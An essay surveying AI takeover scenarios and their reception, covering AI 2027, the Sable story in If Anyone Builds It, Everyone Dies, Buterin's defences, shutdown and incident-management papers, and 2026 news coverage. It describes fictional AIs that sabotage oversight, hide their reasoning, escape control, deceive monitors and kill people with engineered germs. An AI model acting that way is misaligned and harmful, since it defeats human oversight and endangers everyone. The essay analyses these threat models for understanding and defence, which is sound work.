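In the scenario where nobody intends to kill people, robots gain legal rights and outcompete humans for work. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most people starve. In the scenario about states, countries program their drones to retaliate automatically when someone crosses a border, and small clashes escalate into a world war. In a third, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a disease after vaccinating its staff. In a fourth, a small group of people who want humanity to end rehearse their attack in simulations. In the scenario where AIs intend to kill people, they build an economy that runs without humans before they exterminate the survivors.

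The same weapon can belong in different categories, depending on who, if anyone, intended the deaths. In one version of Bostrom's scenario, nanobots hunt people down, so the AI intends the deaths. In the version where people die from loss of habitat, identical nanobots could cause the deaths without anyone having intended them.

This matters for prevention. Better alignment might stop an AI from planning a massacre, but it wouldn't help much in the story about states, where the drones do what their governments told them to. A treaty on automated retaliation might help there. Screening DNA orders could hinder both an AI and a human terrorist, but would do nothing for people starving because robots had bought the farmland. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions, because any power strong enough to prevent these outcomes raises the question of who should hold it.

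### Time to respond

If an AI can prepare in secret and kill everyone in the same second, nobody can respond to the attack. People can only prevent the AI from existing, keep it contained, or block an early step, for example by checking DNA laboratories' orders and customers. This is one reason Yudkowsky wanted to halt AI development. Someone who expects a slower takeover may still support a halt, but can also consider other policies.

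Shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward while it runs only in known data centres, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). The paper recommends that governments prepare to find the hardware a rogue AI is using, stop it from spreading, and ask the public not to cooperate with it. These measures would not help in the nanobot scenario, where the bacteria are already in everyone's blood. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a short period in which an AI can already strategize but still needs computers and networks that people can identify. To act in that period, governments would already need the legal authority to order a shutdown and the means to cut off parts of a network.

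People also have to work out what is happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials advising the president after a worldwide cyberattack. They didn't learn until about a week later in the game that uncontrolled AIs were responsible. The designers chose that delay, so it isn't an estimate of how long a real investigation would take. But officials who wrongly blamed another country could do serious damage in a week.

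A slow takeover can also be hard to detect. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post from April 2023, takes its name from a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme while showing technicians false readings. In its scenario, AIs secretly take control of the leading AI companies and supply profitable robots to rival countries for several years. Human experts could monitor the whole process and still see only what the AIs let them see. One reader replied that the AIs would still need robot factories, drones and laboratories, so governments should keep those under human control. That policy is sensible, but it would not work against an AI that could build its own factories from air and sunlight.

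People may also see the robots and welcome them. A commenter under Turchin's post thought the AI wouldn't need secrecy, because companies would gladly buy its machines and help with whatever it couldn't yet do. The robots' share of the economy would grow until they could outbid people for land, security and political influence. The commenter compared this to the enclosures in England, when landlords pushed villagers off common land. People would have plenty of time to respond, but it might never seem urgent.

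*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines how long people would keep their bargaining power. In its mathematical model, an AI gains less from trading with humans as it depends on them less. Laws protecting people can sustain themselves only while the AI's dependence on humans and the losses from a conflict together outweigh the share of resources that people need. A government that waited until robots could do everything would therefore negotiate from its weakest position.

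Cotra wants researchers to work out how many humans today's AIs depend on and to track the number as it falls. She guesses it is tens of millions. Lee doubted that it would fall to a few thousand while any human work was left, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the machine there breaks down. Cotra thought that if it did fall that far, an AI might need only a small group of people whom it could coerce or who were willing to change sides.

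## Did the newer scenarios escape ridicule?

The newer scenarios were ridiculed too. Since 2025, critics have called stories about engineered diseases and robots science fiction, much as they did with nanobots in 2023. But the critics who argue in detail now mostly question how soon superintelligence will arrive and why people would fail to defend themselves, rather than the chemistry. Others suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful.

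### A germ with a trigger

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI kills almost everyone by the middle of 2030. It also has a happier ending, in which people slow down in time. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had debated nanofactories with titotal two years earlier. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more fun to read.

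In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AIs to speed up its own research. One of them, Agent-4, sabotages work that might expose it. Researchers grow suspicious, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, which wins over politicians and generals by giving them excellent advice. By the end of 2028, AI-managed industrial zones are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs strike a secret deal and are replaced by a single system, Consensus-1, that serves them both.

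At the end of the scenario, when people get in the way of its factories, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until they have infected almost everyone, and then a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

This is recognisably the plot of the diamondoid bacteria, with a germ in place of the machine. It spreads unnoticed, settles in people's bodies and waits for a signal. A disease can't keep the power on, so Kokotajlo and colleagues had robots run a self-sufficient economy first. Their AI also doesn't need to hide its strength. By 2029 everyone in the story knows the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with every week that nothing bad happens.

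Kokotajlo chose a germ even though he took nanotechnology seriously, as his estimates in the debate with titotal show. Exotic machines also appear in minor parts of *AI 2027*. Its arms race includes insect-sized drones that poison soldiers before anyone notices them, similar to the mosquito-like robots that Torres had quoted as madness. A side note suggests that the robot economy might eventually resemble an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The arithmetic works if one ignores food, since a cell ten micrometres across would need about 82 doublings, or 41 days, to cover the oceans.

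The team chose not to show an AI that could talk anyone into anything, because such claims "naturally engender skepticism" and they weren't sure such persuasion was possible. Their AI is instead very good at ordinary lobbying and office politics. They thought the plot would still work if the AI were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. Ricón had recommended much the same approach in 2022.

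They also rejected, at least for their own purposes, the argument that a scenario need not explain how an AI would win. They accepted that predicting a superintelligence's strategy is like predicting a much better chess player's moves, but they thought the project would have lost much of its value if they had simply asserted that the AI would find a way. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, and said this had forced them to be more concrete than people usually are.

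*AI 2027* forecasts that by 2028 people who warned about AI will have become the butt of jokes, because they predicted one disaster after another and none of them happened. This is believable, but it also means that readers can't treat such mockery as evidence against the scenario.

Some readers took the germ scenario seriously. In February 2026, a columnist for the Des Moines newspaper Cityview (2026) quoted the passage about biological weapons as a warning.

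### Air filters against the apocalypse

Most critics of *AI 2027* objected to its dates, according to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He also expected superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, but in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he focused on the scenario's last step. He thought the scenario gave one AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stayed roughly the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and nanobots are an "emerging technology" by 2030. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest should be able to put some sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

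He estimated what such defences could do. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four. Sensors that tell people at once that they are infected, so that they can stay at home, might cut it by a factor of three. Even a crude boost to the immune system in people's airways might add a factor of 1.5. Together:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

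In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 15 others. Cutting transmission 18-fold would lower that to 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. But a factor of three in that reduction depends on people finding out that they are infected, which an AI would design its germ to prevent. Without it, the defences cut transmission only sixfold, and each person with a germ as infectious as measles would still infect two or three others. Buterin's plan therefore relies heavily on another technology he described, which would continually read genetic material from the environment to detect new viruses.

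He conceded that these defences wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, though he thought neither could produce such a sudden, clean victory. He also thought that even mediocre defences might deter an AI, because one already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail at least partly.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that Buterin was assuming a friendly AI that doesn't exist in the story. Nobody in the story works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the best AIs are all on the same side. So people would be asking Consensus-1 and its allies to build the filters and sensors meant to stop Consensus-1.

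Another commenter, Tom Davidson, suggested a way to catch an AI that held back. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. It would be suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what to conclude. He said OpenAI could neglect governance reforms without anyone treating this as proof of bad intentions, because nobody agrees on which reforms it should make. An AI could likewise make a show of funding some defences while neglecting the ones that would work.

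Kokotajlo conceded that reality would probably be "a lot less... clean" than his story. He could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike, and said the team had kept the story simple partly to save words. He still thought the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

Buterin's objection is strong against the claim that nearly everyone would die within hours, but weaker against the claim that the AI would win. He assumes the AI doesn't control every police force or everything people read, whereas in the story it has already captured governments and the media. The two men mainly disagree about whether an AI could gain that much control before anyone stopped it.

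Abram Demski, another reader, returned to the argument from chess, saying that a superintelligence's real method would probably be better than any specific plan people could devise, so finding flaws in this one proved little. Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Buterin's post, asked why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody had already built one to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots encourage.

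Nobody in this exchange mocked anyone. Air filters are familiar enough that a critic could say exactly which step might fail, and Kokotajlo could answer. On Bankless, Yudkowsky described technology that didn't exist yet, and Hoffman could only say that he didn't see how it would come about.

### The tiny machines come back

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, five months after *AI 2027*. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* summarises it. Sable hides its thoughts from its makers and escapes. It gathers human followers, pays criminals, and uses money from a man it has manipulated through gambling wins to build a laboratory for robots and biological weapons in a remote barn. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a separate review, says Sable kills people with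 an artificial "mega–cancer", starting with AI researchers.

Up to this point, Sable mostly uses things on Carlsmith's list, such as money, human helpers and disease. But once it no longer depends on people, it builds nano-factories that make tiny machines as strong as diamond. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil, and anyone still alive dies. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore moved the nanotechnology later in the story without making it less spectacular. They also warn that a superintelligence would probably use weird technology that people hadn't thought possible, so Sable's methods are another lower bound.

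The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues for the tiny machines mainly from biology, and the word "diamondoid" is no longer central. Its best example is the ribosome, which can assemble almost any protein given the right instructions. Proteins can make things that aren't protein, such as bone. An AI might learn to use ribosomes in ways people haven't, or use them to build something better. This argument is easier to follow than the old story, and it starts from machines that certainly exist.

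The supplement also repeats the claim about proteins and static cling that titotal criticised in 2023. Other criticisms seem to have had more effect. Yudkowsky and Soares now discuss bone, wood and fingernails as exceptions. They attribute diamond's advantage over wood mainly to its dense and regular bonds, since individual bonds are about equally strong in both.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the physicist Richard Feynman as evidence that people can foresee a technology long before anyone builds it. In a 1959 lecture, Feynman calculated that all the world's books could fit into a cube of material about an eighth of a millimetre wide. Computer memory has shrunk enormously since then, but the storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds one fifty-seventh as much, making it about 6,000 times less dense. Feynman was right about what physics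 allowed, but after more than six decades a huge industry has got only part of the way there. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AIs will work much faster, which returns to the question that divided Kokotajlo and titotal.

### A robot that can't open a door

The book got plenty of scorn. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told The Spectator that the Sable story was "crap", and that people who talk about the end of the world are making things up because everyone likes to "get tingly". He was just as dismissive of robots, which other writers had offered as the believable alternative to nanobots. He said anyone chased by a killer robot could shut the door, because the robot wouldn't be able to open it.

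The door joke is about the robots of 2025, so it is little evidence of what a superintelligence could design. Brooks's better argument was that new machines always take much longer to spread than people expect, as self-driving cars had, so there would be time to stop a hostile AI. This argument resembles Lee's later argument with Cotra, and it applies to any takeover that needs a robot economy.

*The end is nigh* mocked the Sable story even though it used cancer, a much more familiar cause of death than nanobots. The review called the story a "sci-fi scenario", added a mock spoiler alert before saying that everyone dies, and remarked that the first victims were AI researchers, "of course".

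Reviewers also brought up old predictions about nanotechnology, which advocates could not erase by dropping nanobots from new stories. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cited Yudkowsky's failed prediction, put in writing decades ago, that nanotechnology would arrive and destroy humanity by 2010. But the reviewer used the failure to warn readers against judging the argument by the person making it, since even a serial doom-monger might be right.

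Other negative reviews criticized the reasoning. In *More Was Possible*, Collier, who knew the subject well and later moderated Lee and Cotra's debate, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier work but much less coherent, with examples that didn't quite make sense. Transformer's *Book Review* found the core arguments fairly intuitive but expressed disappointment that the book wasn't the masterpiece that might have pushed governments to act. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), published in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, treated the matter as open.

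Several reviewers took the book seriously. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said the only question worth asking about such a claim was whether it was correct. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* called the first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. The reviewer wasn't persuaded but would happily recommend the book to newcomers. A LessWrong *Book Review* agreed with the book's title after adding "probably" before "dies". The Spectator's writer quoted Brooks but still called the book important and thought people should err on the side of caution.

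These reviews are poor evidence about nanobots in particular. The book includes a disease, robots and tiny machines, so nobody can tell which made a reader laugh or worry. Reviewers are also unusual readers, and many already had opinions about Yudkowsky. An experimenter could get a clearer answer by giving similar groups versions of the same argument that differ only in the weapon, then asking each group how likely a takeover seemed.

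### Torres changes again

In June 2023, Torres dismissed the fear of extinction by AI, partly because nobody could explain how it would happen. By October 2025, Torres accepted much of what Yudkowsky and Soares said about superintelligence. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* says an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", although Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building one.

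In the article, Torres compares people to ants in the way of a new road, and asks why anyone would expect humanity to last long beside something that could outmanoeuvre it in every important way. This is a fairly standard argument that names no weapon and leaves the mechanism unstated. In 2023 Torres had dismissed a similar appeal to unforeseeable powers as an appeal to magic.

No better scenario seems to have changed Torres's mind. In the journal paper *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines an AI that discovers new physics and kills everyone over a week, by means that people could never understand even in principle. Torres doesn't endorse this story and uses it only to ask why extinction would be bad. In the same paper, Torres remains "quite skeptical" of AI doomers. The two positions are compatible if the scepticism is mainly about whether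 superintelligence is coming soon.

In a footnote, Torres dismisses *AI 2027* as "mostly sci-fi speculation". The footnote appeals to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that contains it. Suppose a story has ten details, each with a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are (the figures are made up). The chance that it gets all of them right is:

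0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%

*AI 2027* has far more than ten details, so it will almost certainly be wrong as a whole. That fits its own description of itself as one of many possible futures. But most of the details could be wrong without changing the death toll. For example, the AI could use eight germs instead of a dozen, or attack in 2033. Estimating the danger requires adding up the probabilities of all the versions that end badly, which the footnote doesn't attempt.

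Both of Torres's complaints are reasonable, but together they rule out almost any scenario an advocate could write, whatever weapon it uses. Advocates who don't explain how an AI would kill people have no believable account, but explaining it in detail makes the story improbable.

Torres's opinion of the people involved hasn't softened. Torres spends most of the October article arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares secretly want digital "posthumans" to replace our species, mentions nanotechnology only to mock the prediction for 2010, and doesn't discuss Sable's weapons. One of the harshest critics of Yudkowsky's nanobot story, Torres now wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. That is a stricter policy than the one favored by Yudkowsky and Soares, who would like people to build superintelligence once they know how to do so safely.

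### September 2026

When Coxon's resignation post spread in September 2026, two of his former colleagues at Anthropic supported it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

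In the statements VandeHei and Allen quoted, none of the three researchers named a weapon. The reporters complained that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but also thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen models the public hadn't. The researchers' jobs made them credible, so a better choice of example had very little to do with this wave of attention.

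Reporters then had to supply the examples themselves. Axios suggested that a rogue AI might develop biological or chemical weapons for people who wanted them, cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack, or centralise power in a way that brought down civilisation. It might also help build stronger versions of itself before humans understood what was happening. Axios didn't mention nanobots in its explanation of how AI would kill people. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News opened with an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and an Earth covered in paper clip factories. On 17 September, Scripps News also published *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026).

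The paper clips come from an old thought experiment about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal without limit. The scenario is at least as strange as the nanobot ones, and an AI that turned the planet into factories would need machines that could build more machines. But the thought experiment is about what goal an AI might have, so people can repeat it without explaining how the factories get built.

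Nanotechnology was still common in forecasts of what AI would invent. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, said that anyone following the subject would eventually read that nanotechnology and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun would arrive within a few years of AI research being automated. It quoted Cotra, who expects a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally startling, within a year or two. Epoch AI thought people should consider more carefully what building such things would take, and titotal had asked for something similar in the case of nanobots.

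The sceptics of September 2026 sounded much like those of 2023. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". He suspected that AI companies liked them because they helped with recruitment. VandeHei and Allen reported a similar accusation, that Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Commercial motives are worth suspecting, but they don't explain Coxon's behaviour well, because he had just resigned.

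LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, said that any estimate of the odds of doom was a wild guess, but that it was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lead to modern AI, had recently put the chance at 10–20%, though he too called such numbers guesses. Axios also reported a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts estimated how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies carried on as they were. They gave 21% for cyberattacks and weapons and 12.8% for false information. The survey counted harms far short of extinction as catastrophes, so the figures are evidence that experts were worried, but not that they believed any particular story about the end of the world.

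On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Someone who thinks the whole danger is invented has no reason to care whether a scenario involves nanobots, germs or drones.
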